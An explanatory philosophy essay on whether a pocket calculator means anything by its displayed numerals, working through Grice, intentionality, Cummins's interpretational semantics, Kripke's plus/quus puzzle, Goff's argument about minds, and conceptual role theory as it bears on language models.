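# Does a calculator mean anything by its symbols? Meaning, goals and artificial systems

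## The question and the senses of "meaning" it turns on

A pocket calculator shows 5 when someone presses 2, +, 3 and =. The figure stands for the right number, and most people would readily say that it means five. It is harder to say who or what means five by it. The person at the keys may not have known the answer, and the engineers who designed the chip probably never thought about this particular sum. The machine produced the figure, but it is a battery, a chip and some switches, and it does not seem to want anything or believe anything about numbers. Philosophers of mind and language have long used simple machines like this one to test their theories of what makes a symbol mean something. The answer also bears on computer programs that now write whole essays, because people disagree about whether those programs mean anything by them.

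The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* separates the task of saying what a symbol means from the task of saying which facts give it that meaning. The first task is easy for "5", since nobody disputes what the numeral stands for. The dispute is over whether the facts that give it this meaning lie in the machine's workings, in its history, in the people around it, or in something that only a mind can supply.

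### Four uses of "means"

Part of the trouble is that the verb "mean" has more than one sense. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) compares "Those spots mean measles" with a sentence saying that three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, so it makes no sense to add "but he hadn't got measles". Three rings can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, if the conductor has made a mistake. We can also put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and ask what the conductor meant by them, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

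The spots are an example of *indication*, in which a reliable sign carries information without anyone meaning anything by it. Smoke indicates fire in this way, and a lit digit on a calculator's display indicates that the battery has some charge. If the calculator works, a 5 after an addition also indicates that the numbers someone entered add up to five, though not which numbers they were.

*Expression meaning* is what a word, numeral or sentence means in a language, whoever produces it. In decimal notation, "5" stands for five on a price tag, a blackboard or a display. Like the bus bell, and unlike the spots, a numeral keeps its meaning even when it appears in the wrong place.

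*Speaker meaning* is what someone means by producing a sign on a particular occasion. If a cook in a noisy kitchen holds up a calculator showing 5 to tell a waiter how many guests are coming, the cook means that five guests are coming, which is more than the numeral itself means. Schoolchildren who type 07734 and turn the calculator upside down, so that the display reads "hELLO", mean a greeting rather than the number 7,734. Grice pointed out that what a speaker means can differ in this way from the sign's standard meaning. He was inclined to think speaker meaning the more basic of the two, but admitted that this was controversial.

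The last use concerns the *content of a mental state*, which is what the state is about and what would make it correct. Someone who reads the display comes to believe that two and three make five. That belief is about numbers, and it is correct if two and three do make five. It has this content even if the person never expresses it.

When a calculator works, all four uses seem to pick out the same number, so they are easy to confuse. A small fault shows how they differ. Most calculators build each figure out of seven bars, and 5 differs from 6 only in the bar at the lower left. Suppose this bar is stuck on. Someone enters 2 + 3, the chip produces its usual result, and the display shows 6. As a numeral, the figure means six. It does not indicate that the sum is six, since the sum is not six, but a technician who knows about the fault can tell from it that the chip's result was either five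 or six. A user who trusts the display will believe, falsely, that two and three make six. Unless someone is showing the calculator to someone else, it is not obvious that there is a speaker at all.

It is contested whether the calculator could be the speaker, or whether some state inside it could have content as the user's belief does, and ordinary usage does not settle either question. Grice noticed a similar awkwardness with traffic lights. The change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by that particular change. Even so, it seemed to Grice that there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" in the background. A calculator's display is in much the same position. People set the system up and other people rely on it, but nobody means something by this 5 in the way the conductor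 means something by the three rings.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate it in *Intentionality*: beliefs and ideas can be about icebergs or the number 7, which are not themselves about anything. The term comes from medieval philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits its modern revival to the late nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. Aboutness is an odd relation because one side of it need not exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but people who believed in Poseidon had a belief about him specifically.

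Intentionality, the property of being about something, is easily confused with having an intention. As Speaks (2007) explains in *Intentionality*, an intention is one type of mental state that is about something, alongside beliefs and desires, and it is no more essential to aboutness than they are. The similarity between the two words therefore doesn't show that meaning depends on having purposes, and that claim needs a separate argument.

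Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality, or aboutness, and that nothing else does. The second claim looks false, since words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental states. One could make it true by definition, and Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, does define intentionality as a feature of certain mental states. Speaks instead treats the link between aboutness and minds as a claim that could be false. Using "intentionality" for aboutness in general is more helpful with a calculator, because we can then grant that the 5 is about something and ask where its aboutness comes from.

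The usual way to save Brentano's claim is to divide intentionality into two kinds. A thing has *original intentionality* if it is about something independently of how anyone interprets or uses it. It has *derived intentionality* if it is about something only because someone with a mind made it, uses it or reads it that way. Ellis, in the introductory essay *Intentionality*, gives the example of a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. It would be a stretch to call the slab a map, because the match is a coincidence. But if someone makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who plans to visit the town, the same pattern does represent the place. On this view, only minds have original intentionality, and the calculator's 5, like the stencil, has derived intentionality.

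Language seems to fit the same scheme. One well-developed account, which goes back to Grice, explains what an expression means in a community by what speakers mean when they use it, and explains what speakers mean by their communicative intentions. These are roughly intentions to affect an audience by getting it to recognise those very intentions. Critics reply, as Speaks reports, that people also use language to think, and that some normal communication takes place without such intentions. Even if the account succeeds, it moves the question to the mind, since intentions are themselves about something and we can still ask what makes them so.

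Some philosophers reject the division between original and derived intentionality altogether. Dennett, speaking for himself in a later part of the text with Haugeland, uses the example of a shopping list. The marks on the paper have derived intentionality. If the shopper leaves the paper at home and remembers the items, then whatever stores them in the brain has, for Dennett, "exactly the same status as the trails of ink on the paper". Ellis describes a related argument that evolution designed human beings in something like the way human beings design machines, so there is no reason to think human aboutness more special or more basic than a machine's. Dennett counts Searle and Jerry Fodor among the believers in original intentionality, and Ruth Millikan, Donald Davidson and "almost everyone else in AI" among the doubters. If the doubters are right, one can no longer dismiss the calculator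 because its aboutness is merely derived, since the same would be true of its user's thoughts.

### Syntax and semantics

A calculator handles symbols by their shape, or more exactly by voltage patterns that its circuits can tell apart. Philosophers call this side of a symbol system its *syntax*. Its *semantics* is what the symbols stand for. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, compares syntax to a game such as peg solitaire, where the rules determine which moves are allowed from each position and nothing outside the board matters. Arithmetic can also be treated as such a game, and its tokens then "lead two lives", one as meaningless markers moved by rule and one as symbols for numbers. If every starting formula is true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, a machine that just follows the rules will produce only truths. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax,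 the semantics will take care of itself". A device that works on shapes alone can therefore be very good at sums.

The rules do not determine what the shapes stand for. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "= 5 = 1 ÷", which look like gibberish. If "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, the string reads 1 + 1 = 2, and under the full key the machine's other outputs come out true as well. There are over a trillion ways to assign the usual meanings to the fifteen symbols, and nearly all of them yield nonsense. Because readings that make the outputs true are so rare, Haugeland takes finding one as a reason to think that it genuinely connects the tokens with numbers, though nothing in the tokens themselves singles out that reading.

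Searle drew a much harsher conclusion from the same division of labour. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4", but on Searle's view it has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. He held that the computer has "a syntax but no semantics", and that any intentionality it appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He thought this was obvious for a desk adding machine, and he extended the conclusion to every program with the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man follows rules for symbols he does not understand. Haugeland presents the same fact about rules and shapes as the founding inspiration of cognitive science, so the fact alone cannot decide between their views.

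### The argument from the calculator to AI

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. Engineers train it to predict how a piece of text continues, and they usually train it further to give responses that people or automatic tests score well. If someone types "What is 2 + 3?", the model will produce "5", as a calculator does, and it can add a paragraph about why.

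One argument runs from the calculator to systems of this kind:

1. To mean something by a symbol is to use it in order to achieve something.
2. A calculator is not trying to achieve anything.
3. So a calculator means nothing by its symbols.
4. AI systems are like calculators in this respect.
5. So AI systems mean nothing by their symbols either.

Much of this argument is familiar. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia that someone has loaded into a computer and fitted with a question-answering program. A naive user might take the system for another mind, but it is still a tool and "has no goals of its own", apart from the artificial and derived goal of answering correctly. They call this line of thought persuasive but add that "it is not really an argument". *Artefacts*, a section of the textbook *Computers and Thought*, sets out the similar claim that machines have no intentionality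 because their states depend purely on human ends and they cannot have goals of their own. Neither version explains why a lack of goals should matter to meaning. Step 1 is meant to provide that explanation, and the argument depends heavily on it.

The argument also depends on using "means" in one sense throughout. The phrase "means something by a symbol" concerns speaker meaning. If "means" stood for indication, step 1 would be false, since measles spots indicate measles even though nobody uses them to achieve anything. And someone who moves from "the calculator means nothing by 5" to "the 5 means nothing" has switched from what a speaker means to what a numeral means.

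The argument can be challenged at several steps. One could reject step 1 by tracing content to something other than aims. On some of the theories that Speaks lists, an inner state is about whatever normally causes it, or about whatever it has the biological function of accompanying. One could reject step 2 by saying that a calculator does have an aim, to get sums right, and that this is still an aim even though it came from the designers. One could answer step 4 by saying that some AI systems, unlike calculators, are agents, which choose actions in pursuit of an end, often over many steps and with tools such as a web browser. Or one could accept step 3 and still hold that the display has a meaning, since "5" is a numeral in a shared notation and may stand for five in that notation whether or not the calculator meant anything.

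## What happens inside a calculator and which function it computes

If something other than an aim gives the calculator's 5 its meaning, the natural place to look first is inside the machine. Its parts are simple enough for us to follow a sum from the keys to the display.

### From key press to display

Pressing the 2 key closes an electrical contact. The chip checks the keypad many times a second, detects the closed contact and stores a pattern of voltages for that key in a small memory called a register. Each memory cell holds either a high or a low voltage, which engineers usually write as 1 and 0. The pattern for the 2 key is 0010, which is also how two is written in binary, where the places count ones, twos, fours and eights from right to left. Pressing + stores a code for the operation, pressing 3 puts 0011 in a second register, and pressing = sends the contents of both registers to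 the adder.

The adder consists of gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes the simplest version, which adds two one-digit binary numbers by sending both to two gates at once. The exclusive-or gate outputs 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and its output is the right-hand digit of the answer. The AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and its output is the carry. For 1 + 1, the exclusive-or gate outputs 0 and the AND gate outputs 1, so the answer is 10, which is binary for two.

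Longer numbers need a circuit of this sort for every column, with extra gates that bring in the carry from the column to the right. For 2 + 3 the columns look like this:

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Another circuit converts 0101 into signals for the seven bars of the display. It switches on every bar except the upper right and the lower left, and the user sees a 5. (Many calculators store each decimal digit as a separate group of four binary digits. This complicates the carrying but makes no difference to 2 + 3.)

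All of this is syntax, since the gates respond to voltages whatever the patterns stand for.

### What makes the device an adder

Addition relates numbers to numbers, and numbers are not voltages or key presses. It is therefore not obvious how a physical thing can add at all. The philosopher Robert Cummins gives what is probably the best-known answer. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, starts from a function that the machine literally satisfies, which takes sequences of key presses to displays. Call this function g. Addition comes in by way of an interpretation, an assignment of numbers to the machine's physical states. The device is an adding machine if we can interpret both its key presses and its displays as numbers, and if pressing the keys for any two numbers would normally cause the display for their sum. Writing I for the interpretation, and *a* and *b* for the key presses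 that enter the two numbers, the requirement is:

I(g(*a*, *b*)) = I(*a*) + I(*b*)

Cummins uses London's Tower Bridge to picture how a calculator adds. The lower span is the causal process that runs from keys to display, the upper span is addition, and the interpretation connects the two. If we start with the key presses for 2 and 3, we get five whether we let the machine run and then interpret the display, or interpret the key presses and then add.

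On this account, representation is nothing more than the match between the two spans. For Cummins, the machine represents numbers in the more important sense "because it adds", rather than adding because it represents numbers. Suppose someone crosses the wires to the display so that the shape 8 appears whenever the sum is five. To us the shape still has its expression meaning in decimal notation, eight, but in the system it stands for five. We could discover this by working out which assignment of numbers makes the machine's behaviour come out as addition. Cummins points out that we could not describe the display as scrambled unless its states had a meaning in the system apart from their conventional one. An archaeologist who dug up an unfamiliar adding machine would have to learn to read it in the same way.

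This gives the calculator's states a kind of content that does not depend on anyone's familiarity with the numeral "5". Cummins compares it to the way a graph represents a set of data or a parabola represents the path of a projectile, and he regards it as very different from the intentionality of thoughts. This kind of content comes in degrees, because a model can match its target more or less well.

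### Readings that fit equally well

The account requires only that some interpretation fits, and usually more than one does. A single gate is enough to show this. Take a gate whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high counts as 1 | If high counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
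| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If high counts as 1, this is an AND gate. If high counts as 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Block gives a similar example with states of 4 and 7 volts, and treats it as a convention which voltage counts as 1.

Under the reversed convention, a whole adder computes the sum of its two inputs plus 1, instead of just their sum. Reversing the digits turns the pattern for any number *n* from 0 to 15 into the pattern for 15 − *n*, so inputs of 2 and 3 become 13 and 12. With the final carry counted as a fifth digit, an output of *n* becomes 31 − *n*, so 5 becomes 26. The carry into the first column, which is always low, now counts as 1. The circuit therefore computes 13 + 12 + 1 = 26. The same holds for every pair of inputs, since (15 − *a*) + (15 − *b*) + 1 = 31 −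 (*a* + *b*).

A four-column adder that receives 1110 and 0011 will produce 0001, because the last carry has no column to go to. If the patterns stand for unsigned numbers, the adder has computed 14 + 3 = 1, which is an overflow error, since 17 needs a fifth column. But to allow for negative numbers, engineers often let the leftmost place count as −8 instead of 8. Then 1110 stands for −8 + 4 + 2, or −2, and the adder has correctly computed −2 + 3 = 1. If the adder receives 0111 and 0001, its output is 1000, which is a correct 8 on the unsigned reading and an incorrect −8 on the signed one. The voltages are the same on both readings, so they do not determine whether the adder has made a mistake.

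Looking at more of the machine can help us choose between readings. If the display circuit turns 1110 into "−2", for example, the signed reading fits the device as a whole better than the unsigned one. But this helps only up to a point, because we can reinterpret the display too. Suppose each numeral names double its usual number, so that "2" names four, "3" names six and "5" names ten. Then "2 + 3 = 5" means that 4 + 6 = 10, which is true. Every other correct addition also comes out true, since 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), and tripling the numbers would work just as well.

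The × key singles out the ordinary numbers only if something has already settled that "×" stands for ordinary multiplication. If it does, then on the doubled reading "2 × 3 = 6" means that 4 × 6 = 12, which is false. In general, if each numeral names *k* times its usual number, the multiplications stay true only if *k*²*ab* = *kab*, which requires *k* to be 1 (or 0, which would make every numeral name zero). But if "×" stands for half the product of two numbers, then on the doubled reading "2 × 3 = 6" means that half of 4 × 6 is 12, and everything comes out true again. Haugeland was right that readings which make a system's outputs come out true are rare among all possible readings, but they are not unique.

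Cummins recognises this problem. If any one-to-one matching counted as an interpretation, every adding machine would also be a multiplying machine, and designing calculators that can multiply would have been no achievement. The display shows 4 after both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, but someone reading it as a product would have to take it as four in the first case and three in the second, which means doing the multiplication themselves and ignoring the display. Cummins calls this cheating and requires interpretations to be "direct", meaning that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He admits that he can't define directness. He also considers a reading on which the display "5" stands for Richard Nixon and every other numeral stands for its usual number. This reading fits a function that is just like addition except that Nixon replaces five. Cummins finds it intuitively clear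 that the function is too contrived to count, but he has no general account of why.

Directness rules out the product reading, but it may not rule out doubling, which a child could do in the head. Cummins would probably exclude doubling, since he denies that a simple adding machine computes 2π times the sum. The machine finds only the sum, he argues, and leaves the multiplication to whoever interprets the output. Yet someone who grew up with the doubled notation would read "5" as ten without calculating, and Cummins himself allows that people learn to read new notations fluently. He accepts that a machine simulates many functions at once, but argues that this does not harm the usual explanation of how it adds. That seems right if we want to know why a shopkeeper can rely on the machine, but it does not help much to explain why "5" means five rather than ten, because the machine's workings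 fit both readings.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It leaves the numerals with their usual meanings and concerns the "+". Kripke did not put the argument forward simply as his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his description of it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now meets 68 + 57. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of a rival function, *quus*:

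- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, but the two functions agree on every sum the person has done so far. The puzzle is to find a fact about the person that made "+" mean plus all along. It can't be an explicit instruction about 68 and 57, since there was none. If the person replies that to add is to count out one number after the other, a sceptic can ask the same question about "count". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents this as a challenge to whether there are any facts about what words mean or what thoughts are about, not merely to whether we can discover them.

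One possible reply is that a person means plus by having a mechanism in the brain like the one that makes a calculator give 125 when we type 68 + 57. Kripke discusses this reply only briefly. According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), his remarks on the view that minds are like programs were for a long time available mainly in one long footnote. His objections depend on the word "machine" being ambiguous.

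If "machine" refers to a program, it is a set of instructions in symbols, and someone has to interpret them. In *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, DeLancey reports that Kripke answers the suggestion that the person learned an algorithm by saying that the algorithm is open to the same doubt as the word "plus". For example, an instruction to carry a 1 could mean to carry it unless one of the numbers is 57 or more.

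If "machine" means a physical object, the machine is finite. An ordinary calculator accepts perhaps eight digits, while addition is defined for numbers of any length. Everything the calculator can do therefore fits both addition and countless other functions that differ from addition only for longer numbers.

Physical objects also break down. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, stresses Kripke's point that what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to find out. So we can't simply assume that a broken calculator is still an adder and that some of its answers are mistakes. The calculator with the stuck bar shows 6 for 2 + 3, which is an error if the device is an adder but correct if its job is to compute whatever function the display now gives. One can reply that nobody designed it for that job, but this appeals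 to the machine's history and purpose, or proper function, and not to its present workings.

### Goff's argument from calculators to minds

The philosopher Philip Goff has turned these points about machines into an argument that the mind is not physical. Goff (2021), in *Can Calculators Add?*, starts with a cheap calculator that can't handle numbers above 100, and a version of quus that differs from plus only above 100. Since the machine never reaches the numbers on which plus and quus disagree, Goff says that there is no fact of the matter about which of them it performs. Every calculator has some such limit, so we can define a quus for each one. A brain has a limit too. The argument then runs as follows:

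1. If my mathematical thought were reducible to the physical functioning of my brain, there would be no fact of the matter about whether I perform plus or quus.
2. There is a fact of the matter about whether I perform plus or quus.
3. So my mathematical thought is not reducible to the physical functioning of my brain.

Goff shared a short version of the argument again in April 2026, but the idea is older. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Ross argued that a thought such as *N* × *N* = *N*² has a definite form in a single case, and that no physical process can be so definite. Two recent papers draw on Kripke in a similar way. *Quadders and Zombies* (2024) argues that the physical facts do not fix what thoughts are about, and *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that nothing can follow a mathematical rule by its physical properties alone. Goff's three-step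 argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

#### The reply from mechanism

Premise 1 depends on the claim that a calculator's physical features do not determine whether it adds. *Feser on Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), an early reply to Feser, grants that inputs and outputs alone cannot settle the matter, but questions whether the same is true of all the machine's physical features. Alex Popescu argues more fully, in a comment on Goff's post, that engineers know how the calculator works and that this knowledge shows the + key does not produce quaddition. Someone could doubt that we know the mechanism, or the laws of physics behind it, but Popescu holds that this would be a doubt about our knowledge, and that there would still be a fact about which function the machine computes.

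The adder described above partly supports Popescu. Suppose the limit is 57 and the calculator handles eight digits. To compute quus, the chip would need a circuit that compares each input with 57 and displays 5 if either is too large. We could open the case and see that there is no such circuit, or type in 68 + 57 and see that the calculator displays 125 rather than 5.

A quus whose limit lies beyond the calculator's range is a harder case. *Quus, Redux* (2022) describes a calculator that takes numbers of up to three digits, so another machine could test all one million pairs. A quus with its limit above 999 would pass this test as well as plus does. The post answers that a device that can't represent the limit can't check whether a number exceeds it, so it is pointless to ask whether the device is quadding there. But the same reasoning seems to count against saying that it is adding there.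 The test establishes that the device computes a finite function, the part that plus and quus have in common.

Perhaps we can say more by asking what the calculator would do if it were larger. This may be circular, because we might choose the larger calculator on the grounds that it adds. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the standard account of computing meets Kripke's criticisms without circularity. The construction of the adder suggests one way this could work. Its columns all have the same circuit, and repeating that circuit gives us addition for longer numbers. To get quus, we would have to add a new kind of part. This gives us a reason to describe the machine as an adder without first assuming that it adds.

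Kripke's sceptic could ask why repeating the circuit counts as going on in the same way. According to DeLancey, Kripke answers the suggestion that plus is simpler than quus by saying that simplicity depends on who is judging. But this doubt is hard to confine to arithmetic. We also rely on what counts as "the same" when we say that a longer chain of identical links would hang further down, and few people conclude that there is no fact about how far the chain would hang. For this reason, the reply from mechanism seems to me strong against quus, although it does not show that a finite machine contains the whole of an infinite function.

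Will Clausen, another commenter on Goff's post, rejects the reply. He says that perfect knowledge of the design would not help, because the calculator isn't computing any function, and that there will always be other interpretations. His argument is more convincing for the doubled numbers than for quus. The chip's wiring counts against the quus reading, which requires a part the chip doesn't have, but the doubled reading requires no change to the chip, so the wiring doesn't help us decide whether "5" stands for five or ten.

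Even if we grant this about calculators, premise 1 needs it to be true of brains as well. A commenter, DM, objects that calculators have no beliefs about what they are doing, while people have a general idea of addition and believe they are following it. DM expects that an electronic system with such beliefs would be in the same position as a person. *Quus, Redux* makes a similar comparison with algebra programs, which can work from short descriptions of a function and of numbers too long to write out. Kripke's first objection applies here, since a description also has to be interpreted. But it applies to the descriptions in our own heads too, unless conscious thought has some special way of fixing its content. Premise 1 is also only about how the brain functions, so a physicalist who thinks content depends partly on a person's surroundings or history could accept Goff's whole argument and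 still deny that minds are non-physical.

#### Introspection and the reply from shared practice

According to Premise 2, there is a fact about whether I add or quadd. Goff takes this to be certain from the inside, and says that conscious thought has "a specificity that finite physical mechanisms cannot deliver". Kripke's sceptic does not accept this, because the puzzle about which function a machine computes is supposed to apply equally to which function a person means. Kripke considers and rejects the idea that an inner experience of adding could settle the question. Goff therefore uses Kripke's argument against machines but exempts conscious minds from it. Clausen defends the exemption by saying that anyone who denies that we can think in terms of addition must already understand addition. But one can deny that an inner fact fixes the meaning of "plus" without denying that people know how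 to add.

Hackett takes this view in *Kripke and the tortoise*, a 2026 reply to Goff. The title refers to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise grants that A is true and that A implies B, but will not conclude B without a further rule that permits the step. Given that rule, the tortoise asks for another rule to permit its use, and so on without end. Hackett thinks that definitions of addition fail in the same way, because no statement can determine how we understand it. Instead, we have "norms without forms", which are shared practices that no definition sums up.

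Hackett's main example is learning to play the *Moonlight* sonata. There is no single moment at which a student first plays it, and no list of criteria settles how many mistakes are too many. People still come to agree that the student can play it once nobody sees any further reason to deny it. Hackett applies the same test to calculators. We can examine the outputs, the program, the labels on the keys and the signals the keys send. If we find no reason to deny that the calculator adds, we can say that it does "by the very same standards we use for ourselves".

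Goff could answer that this is about the public word "add", while the feeling of adding is private. Hackett replies with an invented symbol, ⨁, for whatever a person privately means by addition now. If the community later changed its practice, the only evidence that the person was still using ⨁ correctly would be that the use seemed right to them. Hackett concludes that the private meaning is the truly indeterminate one.

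A reader commenting on Hackett's post points out what I think is the main weakness in his reply. There are many acceptable ways to play a sonata but only one right answer to 68 + 57, and people who have never discussed that sum will agree on it. I don't see how a shared attitude explains this unless people already have similar ways of going on, and those look like facts about mechanisms. Still, Hackett does weaken premise 2, because we can be sure that we add without being sure that something inside us fixes what adding is. If he is right, the calculator adds in the same sense as we do, but its workings are only part of the reason, so the chip alone can't be the source of meaning. A different community could reach a different verdict about the same machine.

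### Whether computing requires content

So far we have assumed that computing a function involves numbers, and therefore some assignment of numbers to physical states. Philosophers disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks how a calculator differs in principle from a rock, and one answer is that the calculator's states represent something.

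Eric Dietrich (1989) defends a version of that answer in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*. He imagines that we are trying to work out the design of an unfamiliar calculator. If we enter "2 + 2", it shows only the last 2, but "2 2 +" gives 4. Entering "1 2 3 4 +" gives 7, the sum of just the last two numbers, while "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10. We can explain this by supposing that the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack. Each new number goes on top, and each operation removes the top two and puts the result back. To explain it this way, we have to treat some of the machine's states as numbers and others as states of a stack. Without interpretation, Dietrich argues, we would have only a list of physical changes and could not tell an error from a correct result.

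As Dietrich is aware, this shows that people need to attribute content to a computer to understand it. It doesn't show that the computer has content when nobody is trying to understand it. Dietrich argues for that stronger claim with the example of a program that evaluates "x + 1". To do the addition, the program must look up the value of "x", which might be the expression "6". So the machine treats "x" as standing for something, and Dietrich concludes that computers don't merely manipulate meaningless symbols, as Searle and others had assumed they do. The conclusion is true in a limited sense. By Dietrich's own account, though, "x" stands for another expression inside the machine and not for the number six. Looking up a variable doesn't establish the step from the numeral to the number, which is the step that the doubled reading puts in doubt.

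Frances Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* gives content a smaller role. It defines an adder much as Cummins does, by a mapping from physical states to numbers, and then distinguishes two kinds of content. *Mathematical content* consists of the numbers or other mathematical objects that a device's inputs and outputs stand for, while *cognitive content* concerns things in the world. One of Egan's examples is a component in David Marr's theory of vision that measures how quickly the brightness of an image changes from point to point. The component would compute the same mathematical function in a system for hearing. Scientists say that such components represent light, or the edges of objects, because this helps explain how an animal sees. Egan calls such descriptions an "intentional gloss" and does not count them as part of the computational theory.

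We can apply the distinction to a calculator that adds prices in a shop in the morning and distances on a map in the afternoon. The chip does the same thing both times. If the output is 5, its mathematical content is the number five, and reading it as five euros or five kilometres is a gloss that depends on what people are using the calculator for. Egan treats the mathematical content as essential to the theory, but she does not think it rests on a causal connection with numbers, and says it is hard to see what such a connection would be. She also notes that the mathematical interpretation is partly an idealisation when a function has an infinite domain, as addition does. This fits what we found about quus, because the machine has a finite range and theorists describe it as computing addition for all numbers.

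The mechanistic account goes further and removes content from computation altogether. Roughly, it holds that a system computes if its function is to process states according to rules that depend only on differences between those states, not on what they stand for. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports that many philosophers have settled on this account, but he defends the opposing semantic view, on which laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties. A mechanist can describe the reversible gate completely by saying that its output is high only when both inputs are high, and can treat "AND" and "OR" as two labels for the same behaviour. A defender of the semantic view can reply that AND and OR are different functions, and that we need an interpretation to say which one the gate computes. If the mechanist is right, the calculator can compute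 without meaning anything. On the semantic view, it needs content to compute, and we still have to explain what gives its states one content rather than another.

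## Meaning from what a machine does with a symbol

One proposal is that the calculator's states, if they have content, get it from what the machine does with them. A symbol's *functional role* is the set of causes and effects it has inside a system, and functional-role theories hold that this role gives the symbol its meaning. In the adder, the pattern 0010 appears when someone presses the 2 key or when the sum is 1 + 1. Adding it to 0011 produces 0101, and adding it to itself produces 0100. On a functional-role theory, 0010 stands for two because its role in these steps matches the role of two in sums. If another machine used a different pattern in the same way throughout, that pattern would also stand for two.

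This is close to Cummins's account, but Cummins distinguished the content of a calculator's states from the content of thoughts, while many role theorists want one account for both. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) explain the version for thoughts, *conceptual role theory*, with an example from Block. The equation *f* = *m* · *a* relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it cannot say much about what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about force are still meaningful. According to the theory, they have the concept because they can relate it to others in the right way.

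### Why numerals suit the theory

Someone who knew that cats are mammals and chase mice, but had no connection with any cat, would seem to be missing part of what "cat" means. The corresponding gap for "five" is harder to identify. Nobody has ever seen or touched the number five. We know that it comes after four, that it is the sum of two and three, that it is prime, and so on, and all of these facts relate it to other numbers.

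Logic and arithmetic also allow us to build symbols out of nothing but roles. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol like AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way. A technique called *Church encoding*, after the logician Alonzo Church, shows how to arrange this. Let TRUE be the rule that takes two things and returns the first of them, and let FALSE be the rule that takes two things and returns the second. We can then define AND as follows:

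AND(*p*, *q*) = *p*(*q*, *p*)

If *p* is TRUE, it returns the first item in the brackets, *q*. If *p* is FALSE, it returns the second item, which is *p* itself and therefore FALSE. The result is TRUE only when both *p* and *q* are TRUE, as "and" requires.

Numerals work in a similar way. The encoded 2 is a rule for doing something twice, so 2(*f*, *x*) = *f*(*f*(*x*)), and the encoded 3 is a rule for doing something three times. To add them, we do it three times and then twice more:

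(2 + 3)(*f*, *x*) = 2(*f*, 3(*f*, *x*)) = *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(*x*)))))

That is the encoded 5, and we reached it without connecting any symbol to a number that exists somewhere else. Piantadosi argued in 2021 that a learner could acquire logic and numbers this way without starting with them. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training adjusts neural networks until their internal states interact the way the concepts in some domain do.

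Even here, a symbol's role doesn't fully determine its meaning. If we call the first rule FALSE and the second TRUE instead, the rule we called AND becomes OR, just as the gate did when we reversed the voltages. Which name is right must depend on something beyond these rules, such as which sentences people go on to assert. A richer role can rule out some interpretations. An adder works the same way if we take each numeral to stand for twice its usual number, but if entering 5 also made the machine beep five times, it would be strained to say that the 5 stood for ten.

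### Stored sums and generated sums

If relations between symbols are enough for meaning, it might not matter how a machine keeps track of those relations. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked this idea in his parable *Artificial Addition* (2007), set in a world where people have evolved the ability to add sheep but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a giant table of sums for numbers from zero to one hundred, which experts called Artificial Arithmeticians have typed in by hand. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays "Error: Outrange".

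Some philosophers in this world say that calculators only simulate addition, since anyone who knew what the words meant would see that the answer is four hundred. Others consider this naive and say that the label "thirty-seven" refers to thirty-seven sheep because of its network of relations to other numbers, so a computer's symbol for thirty-seven needs no internal structure. Yudkowsky thinks both groups are avoiding the fact that they don't know how addition works. Their machines play back answers that people worked out elsewhere and cannot generate new ones.

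In a real calculator the symbols do have internal structure, and the results depend on it. The adder gets thirty-seven from the binary digits of twenty-one and sixteen, and the same few circuits would produce an answer for two numbers that nobody had added before.

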